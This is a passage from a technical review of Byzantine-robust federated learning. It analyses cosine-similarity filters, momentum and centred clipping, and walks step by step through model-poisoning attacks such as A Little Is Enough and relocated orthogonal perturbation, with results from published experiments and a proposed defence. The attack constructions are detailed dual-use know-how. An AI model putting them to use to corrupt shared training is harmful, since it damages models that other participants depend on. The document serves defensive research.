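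Their MNIST experiment used the trimmed mean with 17 clients, 8 of which were malicious and sent updates with reversed signs. Every K rounds they drew a new malicious group at random. Momentum with β = 0.99 failed at K = 100, while β = 0.9 still worked at K = 20. The breaking point is roughly the length of the momentum's memory, which is 100 rounds for β = 0.99 and 10 for β = 0.9. A higher β therefore removes more noise but makes momentum easier to disrupt by switching the malicious group.

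Dorfman and colleagues avoid long memories by having clients compute more gradients within a round. The server draws a number J, which is 1 with probability ½, 2 with probability ¼, and so on. Each client computes 2ᴶ gradients at the current model. The server aggregates the clients' first gradients into a₀, their averages over half of the gradients into b, and their averages over all of them into c. It then uses

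a₀ + 2ᴶ(c − b).

On average over J, the intermediate terms cancel, and the result is as accurate as if every client had computed up to T gradients. Each client computes only about log₂T gradients per round on average, or about ten for T = 1,000. A client's identity now has to stay fixed only within a round, and an extra check limits the damage if it changes.

On MNIST, this method was stable for every K. The CIFAR-10 experiments used 25 clients, median aggregation and the IPM attack. Clients turned malicious at random for 10 or 50 rounds at a time, with up to 18 malicious at once. Momentum with β = 0.9 was slightly better in the mildest case, but the new method was clearly better in the two harsher ones. The theory assumes all clients hold similar data, and applying it directly to dissimilar data gives weaker bounds.

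In large federations, a client may also be absent for long stretches. If the server samples 20 of 1,000 clients per round, each takes part about once in 50 rounds, so its momentum reflects a much older model. *Delayed Momentum Aggregation* (2025) still reuses clients' momentum across rounds, although old momentum could hurt performance. With 20 clients and no attackers, its method consistently outperformed FedCM, another momentum method. A method that clips the differences between successive momentum vectors did worst, because clipping distorts honest updates unless the clipping radius is tuned carefully.

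An attacker who can create fake clients does not need to switch between existing ones, because it can abandon an account with a bad record and register a new one. Karimireddy and colleagues suggest that providers register and identify all participants in advance. Ten hospitals can do this easily. A phone network would need the same device check that protection against fake clients already depends on.

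## How far the estimated direction can be from the true one

If the server uses the last global update as its reference r, the gap between r and the current true gradient g is exactly the sum of four parts.

| Part of the error | Definition |
|---|---|
| Staleness | Last round's true gradient minus the current one |
| Changing mix of clients | Average gradient of the honest clients who took part minus the gradient over all honest clients |
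| Sampling noise | What those clients sent, on average, minus their exact gradients |
| Contamination | The global update minus the honest mean |

A running average of global updates shrinks errors that vary randomly from round to round but keeps those that stay the same.

The server cannot measure any of the four, because each involves a gradient that it never sees. It can track proxies such as the spread of the updates, but *A Consistency Principle for Federated Learning* (2026) points out that such measurements are affected by the sampling and staleness of the messages used to compute them.

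### Staleness

In a running average that gives the newest global update a weight of α, the average age of the content is 1/α rounds. Smoothness limits the change in the gradient to Lη‖v‖ per round, so staleness alone can turn the reference away from g by an angle of at most δ, where

sin δ = Lη‖v‖ / (α‖g‖).

When α = 0.1 and the gradient changes by up to 2 per cent of its length per round, the sine of the angle between the estimated and true directions is at most 0.2, so the angle is at most 12 degrees. The limit rises to 30 degrees at 5 per cent, and at 10 per cent there is no useful limit.

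*Exploiting Correlations in Federated Learning* (Edin, Kieffer and colleagues, 2026) adds up angles instead. If the angle between consecutive gradients is at most θ, the angle between gradients j rounds apart is at most jθ. For Lη = 0.1 and plain gradient steps, θ is about 6 degrees, so the gradient could be at a right angle to its old direction after 16 rounds.

For a linear model, one client's updates were highly similar across rounds with both 1 and 32 local steps. For ResNet18, a much larger image network, the similarity weakened as clients took more local steps. The plots show absolute values, so a complete reversal would look like perfect similarity, and a filter needs the sign to tell them apart.

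The model moves as a client takes local steps, so the average of the client's gradients can differ from the gradient at the starting model. *FedLNS* (2026) shows that this difference is at most LηG(E − 1)/2 if the client takes E steps and its gradients are never longer than G. With Lη = 0.01 and G equal to the length of the starting gradient, the bound is 0.31 times that length for 62 steps and 1.25 times for 250.

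Gwardys, Wojciechowski and colleagues (2026), in *Conflict, Feasibility, Faithfulness, Displacement*, measured the combined effect of local steps and random batches. They trained a small network on CIFAR-10 with 20 honest clients, each taking an average of 62 local steps per round. In six of the 60 rounds, they compared each client's update with the exact gradient on that client's own data. The median cosine was 0.85 in round 1, 0.40 in round 20 and 0.28 in round 60, the last of which corresponds to an angle of about 74 degrees. These figures exclude disagreement between clients, because each update was compared only with its own client's gradient.

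Reusing old updates from absent clients can give lower accuracy than averaging only the clients present. *FedSteer* (Zhang, Pereira and colleagues, 2026) compared plain averaging with three existing methods that reuse absent clients' last updates. It simulated 100 honest clients, half of which took part in a round with probability 4 per cent, or about once in 25 rounds, and half with probability 16 per cent. On EMNIST, a dataset of handwritten characters, 90 clients shared one half of the classes and 10 held the other half. The three methods reached accuracies of 24, 28 and 31 per cent, against 31 per cent for plain averaging. With a milder split of 70 to 30, two of the three did slightly better than plain averaging, at about 73 per cent against 72, while the third reached only 29 per cent. *Delayed Momentum Aggregation* claims that cached momentum is a good substitute for a fresh gradient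 only when steps are small and the delay is not too long.

### Sampling noise

Suppose an honest update is g plus independent noise whose squared length is 24‖g‖². The noise is nearly at a right angle to g, so the update is √25 = 5 times as long as g, and its cosine with g is 0.2. Two such updates have an inner product of about ‖g‖² and a cosine of 1/25 = 0.04. The mean of 25 other honest updates has noise of squared length 0.96‖g‖², so it is 1.4 times as long as g. An honest update's cosine with this mean is 1/(5 · 1.4) ≈ 0.14.

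All these numbers follow one rule. If the noise in the reference is independent of the noise in the update,

cos(v,r) ≈ cos(v,g) · cos(r,g).

A better reference raises only the second factor. Here, no reference can lift a typical honest client above 0.2.

Individual clients' cosines vary around these averages. If the noise spreads evenly over 1,000 directions, the standard deviation of the cosine is about 0.03. The table shows the share of honest clients that a fixed threshold then rejects.

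| Reference | Typical honest cosine | Rejected at threshold 0 | At 0.1 | At 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| g itself | 0.20 | 0% | under 1% | 50% |
| Running average, α = 0.1, 25 honest clients | 0.195 | 0% | under 1% | 56% |
| Mean of 25 other honest clients | 0.14 | 0% | 8% | 97% |
| One other honest client | 0.04 | 10% | 97% | 100% |

A server that raised its threshold from 0.1 to 0.2 would go from keeping nearly all clients to losing at least half of the honest ones. It could not determine from the cosines alone where this sharp drop occurs. Mai and colleagues prefer a threshold of zero partly for this reason.

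Worker momentum raises the first factor. If the gradient barely changes while the momentum builds up, the cosine between a typical honest message and g rises from 0.2 to 0.66 with β = 0.9, and to 0.94 with β = 0.99.

A client's cosine with a same-round mean is inflated because the mean usually includes the client's own update. In the noise model, the cosine with the mean of 25 updates is 0.28 if the client's own update is one of them, twice the 0.14 for 25 others. The increase gives no information about g, and malicious clients benefit from it too. Past global updates cannot contain the noise in a client's latest update, so honest clients' cosines with a historical reference are expected to be lower.

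### A changing mix of clients

Momentum and larger batches do not reduce the error caused by differences between clients' data. In the earlier example, the two kinds of honest client have gradients (7,1) and (−1,7). If they are equally common, g = (3,4). In a round with seven clients of the first kind and three of the second, the honest mean is (4.6,2.8), which has a cosine of 0.93 with g. If the server samples clients evenly, such errors cancel over many rounds.

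The clients' deviations from g do not cancel if one kind of client takes part more often, for instance because its phones are newer. With participation rates of 16 and 4 per cent, as in Zhang and colleagues' simulation, the long-run average is (5.4,2.2), which is 31 degrees away from g. The clients that take part more often have a cosine of 0.97 with this reference, and the others have 0.24.

A threshold of 0.3 would now remove the rare clients. The global update then becomes (7,1), the reference follows it, and the rare clients' cosine falls to 0. The filter has excluded half of the honest clients without any attacker, and the reference is now 45 degrees away from g.

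Gwardys and colleagues measured how much honest clients agree. They divided classes among clients using a Dirichlet distribution, a standard method, and varied its concentration. Lower values make the data more uneven. All 20 clients took part in every round, and the server used an aggregation rule designed to limit conflicts between clients. The first two columns of results are theirs, and the last two are calculated from them by assuming that all updates have the same length.

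| Concentration | Mean cosine between two clients | Pairs with a negative cosine | Cosine with the mean of all 20 | Cosine with the mean of the other 19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.081 | 50% | 0.36 | 0.23 |
| 1 | 0.029 | 55% | 0.28 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.005 | 57% | 0.23 | 0.02 |
| 0.1 | −0.014 | 60% | 0.19 | −0.07 |

At a concentration of 0.5, a common setting in experiments, almost all of a client's apparent agreement with the mean comes from its own contribution to that mean. If a filter compared each client only with the other 19, the cosines would be centred near zero.

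The negative mean in the last row is small, but it is large relative to the lowest value possible. The average pairwise cosine of K vectors of equal length cannot fall below −1/(K − 1), because the squared length of their sum would then be negative. For 20 clients, this minimum is −0.053. In a separate test with five clients, each holding two classes that no other client had, the mean was −0.151, compared with a minimum of −0.25, and 99 per cent of pairs had a negative cosine.

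The convergence theory in *Divergence-Based Adaptive Aggregation for Byzantine Robust Federated Learning* keeps noise and client differences apart. It writes σ_L² for the variance of a client's gradient noise and σ_G² for the limit on the squared distance between one client's gradient and the overall gradient. DRAG's clients pull their updates towards the running average with strength c. Its error bound contains a term proportional to

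c(2σ_L² + 9σ_G²),

which neither more rounds nor smaller steps remove. Pulling harder towards an imperfect reference therefore raises the floor on the guaranteed error.

FLDetector keeps a separate history for each client, uses it to predict the client's next model, and flags clients whose models stray from the prediction. *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning* (2025) found that differences between clients' data significantly affect FLDetector, because very uneven data make the predictions harder. In one set of tests, its detection accuracy ranged from 87 to 100 per cent across five degrees of unevenness.

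### Contamination by accepted updates

If every global update contains the same error b, a reference computed as a running average of those updates also contains the error b, because the averaging weights add up to 1.

| α | Noise variance left | Average age | Constant bias left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 33% | 2 rounds | 100% |
| 0.1 | 5% | 10 rounds | 100% |
| 0.01 | 0.5% | 100 rounds | 100% |

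Lowering α does nothing about the bias.

Suppose malicious clients shift every global update by half the length of g, at a right angle to g. With 25 honest clients in the noise model, the noise in one round's mean is 0.98 times as long as g, so the shift is hard to see. A running average with α = 0.1 reduces the noise to 0.22 times the length of g, less than half the length of the shift. Once the shift has fully built up, it turns the reference by 27 degrees. About 65 per cent of it is in the reference after 10 rounds and 90 per cent after 22, and it fades at the same rate once the attackers stop.

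The bias also makes the reference look trustworthy, because it would pass a server's check for steadiness from round to round.

An error in the reference can increase the error in later updates, because the filter then rejects more honest clients and accepts more malicious ones. Suppose each unit of error in the reference adds ρ units to the error of the next global update. If the attack also adds b directly each round, the error settles at b/(1 − ρ) when ρ is below 1. With ρ = 0.5, that is twice b. With ρ at 1 or above, the error grows until something else stops it. Nobody seems to have measured ρ for a real filter, and it surely depends on the threshold and the attack.

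*Graph Representation-based Model Poisoning on the Heterogeneous Internet of Agents* (2025) describes the same loop from the attacker's side. The server averages in the malicious updates without detecting them and sends the contaminated result to all clients, which start the next round from it. To stay hidden, the attackers keep their updates about as close to the previous global update as honest ones are on average, and that global update already includes their earlier malicious updates.

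### Late in training

The noise model above fixes the ratio of noise to gradient, but the gradient shrinks as training succeeds, while the noise generally does not. The next table starts with the same noise, spread over 1,000 directions, and holds it constant as g gets shorter.

| Length of g, compared with the start | Honest cosine with g | Honest updates with a negative cosine, if r = g | Same, if r is a running average with α = 0.1 |
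|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 0.02 | 26% | 40% |
| 0.01 | 0.002 | 47% | 50% |

Once the gradient is a hundredth of its original length, an honest client's cosine is about as likely to be negative as positive, even if the server knows g exactly. Momentum delays this. With β = 0.99, the honest cosine would still be 0.28 when the gradient is a tenth of its original length.

*Secure-CHG* calls the problem "late-stage failure". It models honest updates near convergence as random vectors with mean zero and concludes that about half of them will have a negative cosine with the round's average, as will malicious updates that imitate the noise. This happens because the gradient shrinks relative to the noise. The paper attributes it partly to the updates getting shorter, but dividing every update by 1,000 would not change any cosine.

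The figure of one half is also wrong for the filter in *Secure-CHG*, which compares each client's update with a mean that includes that update. If 25 clients send pure noise, each update's cosine with the mean is about 1/√25 = 0.2, and nearly all the cosines are positive. The filter still fails, because it accepts nearly every client. The figure is right for a reference that does not depend on the client's current update, such as a historical one.

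In *Secure-CHG*, MultiKrum resisted a label-changing attack by 20 per cent of clients for about 20 rounds, but the attack succeeded 42 per cent of the time over the next 30. MultiKrum uses distances, so this result is only weak evidence about cosine similarity. The fall from 0.85 to 0.28 that Gwardys and colleagues reported is better evidence, and Edin and colleagues also found that updates from clients with similar data overlapped much less later in training.

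As a remedy, *Secure-CHG* drops the cosine filter once the loss improves less than half as fast as its recent average, and then scores clients partly by the loss on their own data. Each client reports that loss itself, so a malicious client can report any value.

Trusted data do not solve the problem either. Mai and colleagues compare clients with the server's own gradient because it roughly tracks the global gradient while the model is far from an optimum, but that reason no longer applies near the optimum.

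A historical reference r can also keep the model from reversing direction. Suppose the model has one parameter and the filter keeps only updates with the same sign as r. When the model steps past the minimum, the honest gradients change sign and the filter rejects them all, leaving nothing to aggregate, so neither the model nor the reference changes again. A model with many parameters can turn gradually, but no average of accepted updates can be more than 90 degrees from r. If g is zero, the half of the honest updates that passes the filter still has, on average, a component along r. In the example, this component is 0.12 times as long as the original gradient, so the model keeps moving in its old direction even though g is zero.

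### Adding the angles

In the examples so far, the errors perpendicular to g are 0.2 for staleness, 0.22 for noise, 0.6 for uneven participation and 0.5 for contamination, all relative to the part of the reference that lies along g. If these errors are also perpendicular to one another, their combined length is √(0.04 + 0.05 + 0.36 + 0.25) = 0.84, and the reference is 40 degrees away from g. If they all point the same way, the angle is 57 degrees.

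If the filter accepts every update within 60 degrees of r (a cosine threshold of 0.5), an accepted update can be up to 40 + 60 = 100 degrees away from g, because angles between vectors obey the triangle inequality. At 100 degrees, its cosine with g is −0.17, so it moves the model in the wrong direction.

In general, if the reference is δ away from g and the filter accepts angles up to φ, every accepted update has a positive inner product with g only if

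δ + φ < 90°.

The cosine threshold must therefore exceed sin δ, which is 0.64 for δ = 40 degrees. A threshold of zero gives this guarantee only if the reference points exactly in the true direction.

Honest clients also have to pass. Under the product rule for noise, their typical cosine with r is cos(v,g) · cos δ, and this exceeds sin δ only if

tan δ < cos(v,g).

If honest updates have a cosine of 0.2 with g, a threshold strict enough to guarantee progress rejects most of them unless the reference is within 11 degrees of g. Noise alone puts the running average of 25 honest clients with α = 0.1 nearly 13 degrees from g, so the threshold rejects most honest clients even without staleness, uneven participation or attackers.

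The guarantee covers the worst case, which is rare. *Can We Trust the Similarity Measurement in Federated Learning?* (Wang, Hu and Zou, 2023) illustrates why with two updates that have the same length, cosine and distance to a reference but point in different directions. If the reference r points along 0 degrees in a plane and the true direction g along 40, updates at +60 and −60 degrees both have a cosine of 0.5 with r, but the first is 20 degrees from g and the second is 100.

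In more dimensions, the updates at an angle φ from r form a cone around it. The cosine of such an update with g is

cos φ cos δ + sin φ sin δ cos ω,

where ω is the angle between the directions in which v and g lean away from r. The worst case is ω = 180 degrees, which puts v in the plane of g and r, on the far side of r. A direction picked at random in many dimensions has ω close to 90 degrees, and the cosine is then 0.5 · 0.77 = 0.38, which is comfortably positive. To get a negative value with φ = 60 and δ = 40, ω must exceed 133 degrees, which practically never happens by accident.

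Accepting one bad update also doesn't necessarily make the average bad. If the accepted honest updates have a cosine of 0.9 with g and every update has the same length, it takes more than five updates at 100 degrees to g to cancel one honest update's contribution along g. The server must enforce equal lengths, however, because a single update at 100 degrees that is six times as long has the same effect.

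To aim for the far side of r, an attacker has to know which side that is. It can compute past global updates from successive models, and even with partial knowledge it can estimate g.

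## Small perturbations that add up over many rounds

An attacker can harm the model over many rounds without pulling the global update far from the true gradient g in any single round. Suppose each global update contains a push at a right angle to g that is a tenth as long as g. The cosine of the update with g is still 0.995, and the best guaranteed gain per step is 99 per cent of what it would be without the push. The cumulative harm depends on how the directions of the pushes vary between rounds. Together, 100 pushes of length 0.1 move the model a distance of 10 if they all point the same way, about 1 if each points in a random direction, and 0 if they alternate between two opposite directions.

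Consistency over time is the degree to which an attacker's perturbations point the same way from round to round. It is separate from alignment within a round, the angle between one global update and that round's gradient, which IPM attacks. A consistent perturbation can leave every round early in training well aligned and still ruin the model. Karimireddy and colleagues call such attacks time-coupled.

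As the model drifts away from the minimum, honest gradients pull it back. Suppose the loss along one direction is ½μx², with a low curvature of μ = 0.01, the step size η is 0.1, and each global update contains a push of length b = 0.1.

| Pushes | Typical distance from the minimum | Excess loss |
|---|---|---|
| Always the same way | b/μ = 10 | b²/(2μ) = 0.5 |
| Random sign each round | 0.22 | about ηb²/4 = 0.00025 |
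| Alternating sign | 0.005 | about 0.0000001 |

Halving the step size halves the damage from random pushes but does not reduce the damage from steady ones. The damage from a steady push grows as the curvature of the loss falls. The error floor that Karimireddy and colleagues proved for permutation-invariant rules, δσ²/μ, depends on the curvature in the same way.

### A Little Is Enough

Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019), in *A Little Is Enough*, built an attack on this principle. Earlier attacks and defences had assumed that an attacker must send something far from the honest updates. In their attack, the malicious clients compute the mean μⱼ and standard deviation σⱼ of the honest values for each parameter j, and all of them send

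μⱼ + zσⱼ

for every parameter. The sign makes no difference, and later papers subtract the shift. The attacker doesn't need to see the honest updates if all clients hold similar data, because it can estimate μⱼ and σⱼ from the clients it controls.

The attacker should choose the largest strength z that doesn't make the malicious values stand out. To do this, it counts how many honest values must lie further out than its own for it to control the median. With 50 clients, 24 of them malicious, it needs two, because its 24 identical values then cover the middle of the sorted list.

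Baruch and colleagues choose z so that a normally distributed value falls below the shifted one with probability (50 − 2)/50 = 0.96, which gives z = 1.75. But only 26 clients are honest, and on average only one of them lies beyond 1.75 standard deviations. The attacker needs two honest clients beyond the shifted value, and for normal noise it gets them in only 28 per cent of coordinates. Özfatura and colleagues count only honest clients, so the probability becomes (26 − 2)/26 = 0.923, z falls to 1.43, and the attacker succeeds in about 60 per cent of coordinates. With 5 malicious clients out of 25, their rule gives z = 0.25.

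Baruch and colleagues first measured how much a steady shift hurts when every client applies it and the server simply averages.

| Shift, in standard deviations | MNIST accuracy | CIFAR-10 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96.1% | 59.6% |
| 0.5 | 89.0% | 28.4% |
| 1 | 82.4% | 20.9% |
| 1.5 | 77.8% | 17.5% |

They then tested the attack on CIFAR-10 with z = 1 and 20 per cent of the clients malicious. Plain averaging lost 28 per cent of its accuracy, the trimmed mean 45 per cent and Krum 66 per cent. Bulyan, which uses Krum to select a set of updates and then takes their trimmed mean, lost 52 per cent. Krum lost a third of its accuracy with only 5 per cent of clients malicious.

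Averaging did best because it dilutes the shift. If 24 per cent of clients shift by 1.5σ, the average shifts by only 0.36σ. Krum does not dilute it, because it can select the malicious vector itself, as it does under IPM. But plain averaging fails against a single long vector, so a server cannot rely on it.

### Getting past the filters

In *Aggressive, Imperceptible, or Both*, Özfatura, Özfatura and colleagues (2024) measured how often the malicious values survive. They trained ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 with 25 clients, 5 of them malicious, and worker momentum of β = 0.9. Without an attack, accuracy was 88.5 per cent. Each cell gives the share of malicious values or clients that passed the rule, followed by the final accuracy.

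| z | Median | Trimmed mean | MultiKrum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 66%, 45.4% | 99.9%, 72.7% | 100%, 55.8% |
| 0.5 | 14%, 39.4% | 98%, 36.4% | 100%, 45.2% |
| 1 | 0%, 48.3% | 63%, 47.9% | 100%, 45.3% |
| 1.5 | 0%, 47.5% | 25%, 45.1% | 0%, 87.4% |

The distances between updates explain MultiKrum's sharp change. Suppose the honest updates differ from their mean by independent noise of length s. A malicious client then has four identical copies at distance zero and 14 honest neighbours at squared distance (1 + z²)s², so its score is 14(1 + z²)s². If z is above 1, an honest client scores 18 · 2s² = 36s². The malicious score is therefore lower as long as z is below about 1.25, a threshold between the last strength that passed and the first that failed.

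The median is harder to explain, because accuracy stays below 50 per cent even when it never returns a malicious value. As under IPM, five malicious values at one end move the median by about 0.31σ. The shift is in the same direction every round, so the malicious values steadily move the result even though the median never selects them. The same happens to the trimmed mean.

At z = 0.25, the attack shifts each parameter of MultiKrum's average by 5/18 · 0.25 = 0.07 standard deviations, since five of the 18 averaged clients are malicious. The random noise in the same average is nearly four times as large. But the noise, unlike the shift, partly cancels over time, so with momentum of 0.9 the accumulated shift overtakes the accumulated noise after roughly 250 of the 6,250 training rounds. Accuracy fell by about 30 points.

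A cosine filter does not help much either. In the noise model of the previous section, an honest update has a cosine of 0.2 with g because its noise is 4.9 times as long as g. A malicious update is the honest mean, in which most of the noise has cancelled, plus a shift of length 4.9z‖g‖. Özfatura and colleagues note that this shift is often orthogonal to the honest mean. When it is, the malicious update has a cosine of about 0.63 with g at z = 0.25, and its cosine falls below the honest updates' 0.2 only when z exceeds 1.

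### Removing the consistency

To show that the damage comes from accumulation, Özfatura and colleagues reversed the sign of the attack's shift in every other round and left its length unchanged. Against the trimmed mean on CIFAR-10, the standard attack derailed training, but training converged normally when the sign alternated. The size of the perturbation alone therefore cannot explain the harm.

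They also measured the cosine between the perturbations of successive rounds, averaged over 100 passes through the data.

| Worker momentum β | Cosine between successive perturbations |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.94 |
| 0.9 | 0.995 |
| 0.99 | 0.999 |

Because a standard deviation is never negative, the attack pushes each parameter in the same direction in every round, and only the relative sizes of the pushes change. Any two perturbations therefore have a cosine of at least zero. This rules out a complete reversal, which a turn of 20 degrees per round (a cosine of 0.94) could otherwise produce within ten rounds.

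Part of the change between rounds is estimation error. If the true standard deviations stayed fixed and the attacker re-estimated them each round from 20 honest clients with normal noise, successive estimates would have a cosine similarity of about 0.97. Momentum removes most of this error because successive momentum vectors average mostly the same gradients.

Worker momentum therefore helps the attack by making the perturbation steadier, but weakens it by making the perturbation smaller, because the attacker has to hide within a narrower spread. With β = 0.9, the noise in an honest message is 23 per cent as long as in a raw gradient, so the same z produces a shift 23 per cent as long. In the one-direction example above, the excess loss would fall by a factor of 19. The smaller size matters more in the experiments. Under centred clipping with a radius of 1, accuracy on CIFAR-10 under A Little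 Is Enough was 37 per cent with no momentum, 80 per cent with β = 0.9 and 85 per cent with β = 0.99.

### Where centred clipping is weak

Özfatura and colleagues argue that centred clipping with worker momentum gave "a false sense of security" against time-coupled attacks, because the known attacks were aimed at the wrong point. These attacks add a perturbation to the current honest mean h, but the server clips around the previous global update r. The difference between the malicious update and r is therefore h − r plus the perturbation. If the server clips this difference, it shrinks both parts, and some of what remains is honest progress.

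The attacker can avoid this by adding the perturbation to r. The difference between the last two global models is the step size times r, so the attacker needs only the step size to calculate r. If the perturbation is no longer than the clipping radius τ, the server does not shorten it.

The second weakness is that clipping depends only on distance. Two messages at the same distance from r get the same treatment, whether they point along r, against it or at a right angle to it.

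In the earlier clipping example, with three honest clients, centre r = (3,4) and radius 2, an attacker who sent (−30,−40) shortened the global update by only 10 per cent. If the attacker instead sends r + 2 · (−0.8,0.6) = (1.4,5.2), which is exactly 2 away from the centre, the server leaves it unchanged. The new global update is (2.6,4.3), which is almost the same length as r but turned by 5.7 degrees, and the server uses it as the centre for the next round.

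### Relocated orthogonal perturbation

The attack that exploits both weaknesses is relocated orthogonal perturbation, or ROP. Each round has four steps.

1. The attacker computes r and mixes it with the honest mean to get a target, q = λr + (1 − λ)h, with λ = 0.9 by default.
2. It takes a vector with 1 in every coordinate and subtracts its projection onto q. The remainder is at a right angle to q.
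3. It scales the remainder to a length z, which is 1 by default.
4. It adds r, and every malicious client sends the result.

The perturbation points in nearly the same direction every round because the attack always starts from a vector of ones. A global update usually has both positive and negative entries, so it is nearly perpendicular to the vector of ones, and the subtraction changes that vector little. If the cosine between q and the vector of ones stays within 0.1 of zero, the perturbations of any two rounds are at most 11.5 degrees apart. Unlike A Little Is Enough, the attack does not use the honest clients' standard deviations.

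The perturbation starts to reduce alignment as the attack goes on. Suppose past perturbations have turned r 30 degrees away from g. A new perturbation at a right angle to r, on the side away from g, is then 120 degrees from g, so its cosine with g is −0.5.

Honest messages limit how far r can drift, but clipping weakens them more than it weakens the attack. Suppose a typical honest message lies a distance D from the centre, with D greater than τ. The server shortens its difference from the centre by a factor of τ/D. The attacker's message keeps a difference of up to τ, all in one direction. A rough calculation shows that the two pulls balance when the centre is

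mD/(n − m)

away from the honest mean. With 5 malicious clients out of 25, this is a quarter of D, whatever the radius.

Without momentum, D in the noise model is 4.9 times as long as g, so the error is 1.2 times as long as g. Because the error is longer than the gradient, progress is not guaranteed even at the start of training. With β = 0.9, the error is initially 0.28 times as long as g, and it becomes as long as the gradient only when training has shortened g to 28 per cent of its original length.

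### Malicious updates that match the reference better

Özfatura and colleagues measured how similar the messages were to r during the attack. They trained on CIFAR-10 with similar data on all clients and used centred clipping.

| Radius τ | β | Honest mean's cosine with r | Malicious message's cosine with r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.94 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.77 |
| 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.3 | 0.75 |
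| 1 | 0 | −0.03 | 0.48 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.07 | 0.44 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.04 | 0.27 |

A filter that rejected messages whose cosine with r was below 0.25 would keep the average attacker in all six settings and reject the mean of the honest clients in five. Individual honest clients would have even lower cosines, because their messages are noisier than the mean.

The malicious cosine values follow almost directly from how the attacker constructs the messages. A message made of r plus a perpendicular vector of length 1 has a cosine of ‖r‖/√(‖r‖² + 1) with r, which increases with the length of r. The attacker can also raise the cosine by choosing a smaller z.

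The attack partly caused the low honest values. By the time of measurement, r already contained many rounds of accepted perturbations, so the honest mean was compared with a contaminated direction. The table doesn't show how honest clients would score against an uncontaminated reference, which a server under attack does not have.

### Accuracy under the attack

The main experiments used 25 clients, 5 of them malicious, and 100 passes through the data. Where the data differed between clients, the mixture of classes came from a Dirichlet distribution with concentration 1. The table gives test accuracy under centred clipping with τ = 1.

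| Dataset and split | ROP, β = 0 | ROP, β = 0.9 | ROP, β = 0.99 | A Little Is Enough, β = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, similar data | 70.6% | 79.3% | 83.8% | 90.7% |
| CIFAR-10, similar data | 22.8% | 46.2% | 48.9% | 84.6% |
| CIFAR-100, similar data | 6.4% | 10.7% | 19.2% | 59.0% |
| MNIST, different data | 78.8% | 95.4% | 97.7% | 98.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST, different data | 68.0% | 75.5% | 75.2% | 87.3% |
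| CIFAR-10, different data | 19.6% | 23.6% | 26.4% | 60.8% |

CIFAR-100 is harder than CIFAR-10 because it has 100 classes of small photographs. Momentum helps in almost every row, as the rough formula suggests, but at β = 0.99 the damage in the experiments is much greater than the formula predicts. One reason is that g shrinks during training but the error does not.

The abstract reports that the attack reduces accuracy by up to 33 per cent, while the body of the paper reports nearly 35 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 40 per cent on CIFAR-100, both with β = 0.99. The paper's accuracy tables imply a larger loss. On CIFAR-10 with data that differed across clients, centred clipping with τ = 1 and β = 0.99 reached 83.8 per cent accuracy under a weak IPM attack and 26.4 per cent under ROP, a gap of 57 points.

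The attack does not need the smaller radius to work, although some of the results for τ = 0.1 look even worse. On MNIST, when clients held different data and β = 0.99, accuracy was 9.9 per cent, no better than guessing. Centred clipping with this radius also performed poorly in that setting when no client was malicious, so the attack does not explain all of the lost accuracy. This poor performance without an attack also contradicts Karimireddy and colleagues' finding that the radius hardly matters.

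The attack also reduced accuracy under other rules, even though it was designed for centred clipping. With similar data and β = 0.99, CIFAR-10 accuracy was 52.6 per cent under the geometric median and 65.9 per cent under the trimmed mean. The trimmed mean does not use r, which helps explain its higher accuracy.

The attack needs more malicious clients when momentum is used. Without momentum, a single malicious client out of 25 cut CIFAR-10 accuracy to about 60 per cent under centred clipping with τ = 1, compared with 86 to 87 per cent under the other attacks. With β = 0.9, accuracy was 85 per cent with one malicious client, 80 with two, 72 with three and 34 with seven. IPM with seven malicious clients left accuracy at 85 per cent.

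Özfatura and colleagues also varied the angle between the perturbation and the target. With β = 0.9 and similar data, centred clipping reached these accuracies on CIFAR-10:

| Angle | 45° | 60° | 90° | 120° | 135° | 180° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 68.1% | 60.9% | 46.2% | 40.4% | 44.8% | 68.3% |

Exact reversal (180 degrees) and the mildest angle did the least damage. The default of 90 degrees did almost as much damage as the most harmful angle, and it gives the malicious message a higher cosine with r than any larger angle would.

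The attack also did less damage when the attacker added the perturbation to the honest mean instead of to r, with accuracy rising from 46.2 to 63.6 per cent. Making the perturbation 10 or 100 times longer changed little, because the server shortened it to the same radius. An attacker who used only r, without the honest mean, did about as much damage, so the attacker doesn't need to know the honest updates in the current round.

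### Sequential centred clipping

In the same paper, Özfatura and colleagues propose a defence that makes the reference harder to predict. Sequential centred clipping sorts the clients by the cosine similarity between their messages and r and splits the sorted list into three clusters. It then forms buckets by drawing one client at random from each cluster. With 25 clients, this gives eight buckets of three and one bucket with a single client.

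For each bucket in turn, the server averages the messages, clips the average towards the current reference, and uses the result as the reference for the next bucket. The result after the ninth bucket is the global update. An attacker knows the starting reference but not the later ones, because they depend on the random draw.

The sorting is meant to keep malicious clients in separate buckets. ROP clients send identical messages, so they have the same cosine with r and usually fall into the same cluster. When they do, no bucket contains two of them, because the server draws only one client per cluster for each bucket. In the random bucketing that Karimireddy and colleagues proposed, several malicious clients can share a bucket by chance.

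On CIFAR-10, sequential clipping improved accuracy under every attack tested. Without momentum, it was equally robust whether clients' data were similar or different, unlike the other rules. With β = 0.9, which Özfatura and colleagues recommend, accuracy came close to the level without attackers. A version that clips twice restored full accuracy under ROP at every momentum setting, but it did only about as well as ordinary centred clipping against other attacks.

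The paper describes one case where its defence is weak. Clients that use A Little Is Enough stay close to the honest mean, so their cosines with r vary with the honest noise. These clients can land in different clusters and then share a bucket. More momentum narrows the spread of their cosines, which is one reason for the recommended β.

An ROP attacker could produce the same spread on purpose by giving each malicious client a different angle or strength. The clients would then have different cosines with r and fall into different clusters. The paper's claim of complete robustness against ROP is therefore best supported for attackers who do not take the sorting into account.

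Another weakness of the printed algorithm is that a bucket's average completely replaces the current reference if the two are within τ of each other. When this happens in the last bucket, the global update is the average of at most three clients, one of whom may be malicious. The earlier buckets then affect only whether the server clips that average.

### Later tests

The 2024 paper tested both attacks against a range of rules on CIFAR-10, again with 5 malicious clients out of 25 and β = 0.9. Without attackers, every rule in the table reached 87 to 90 per cent accuracy on similar data.

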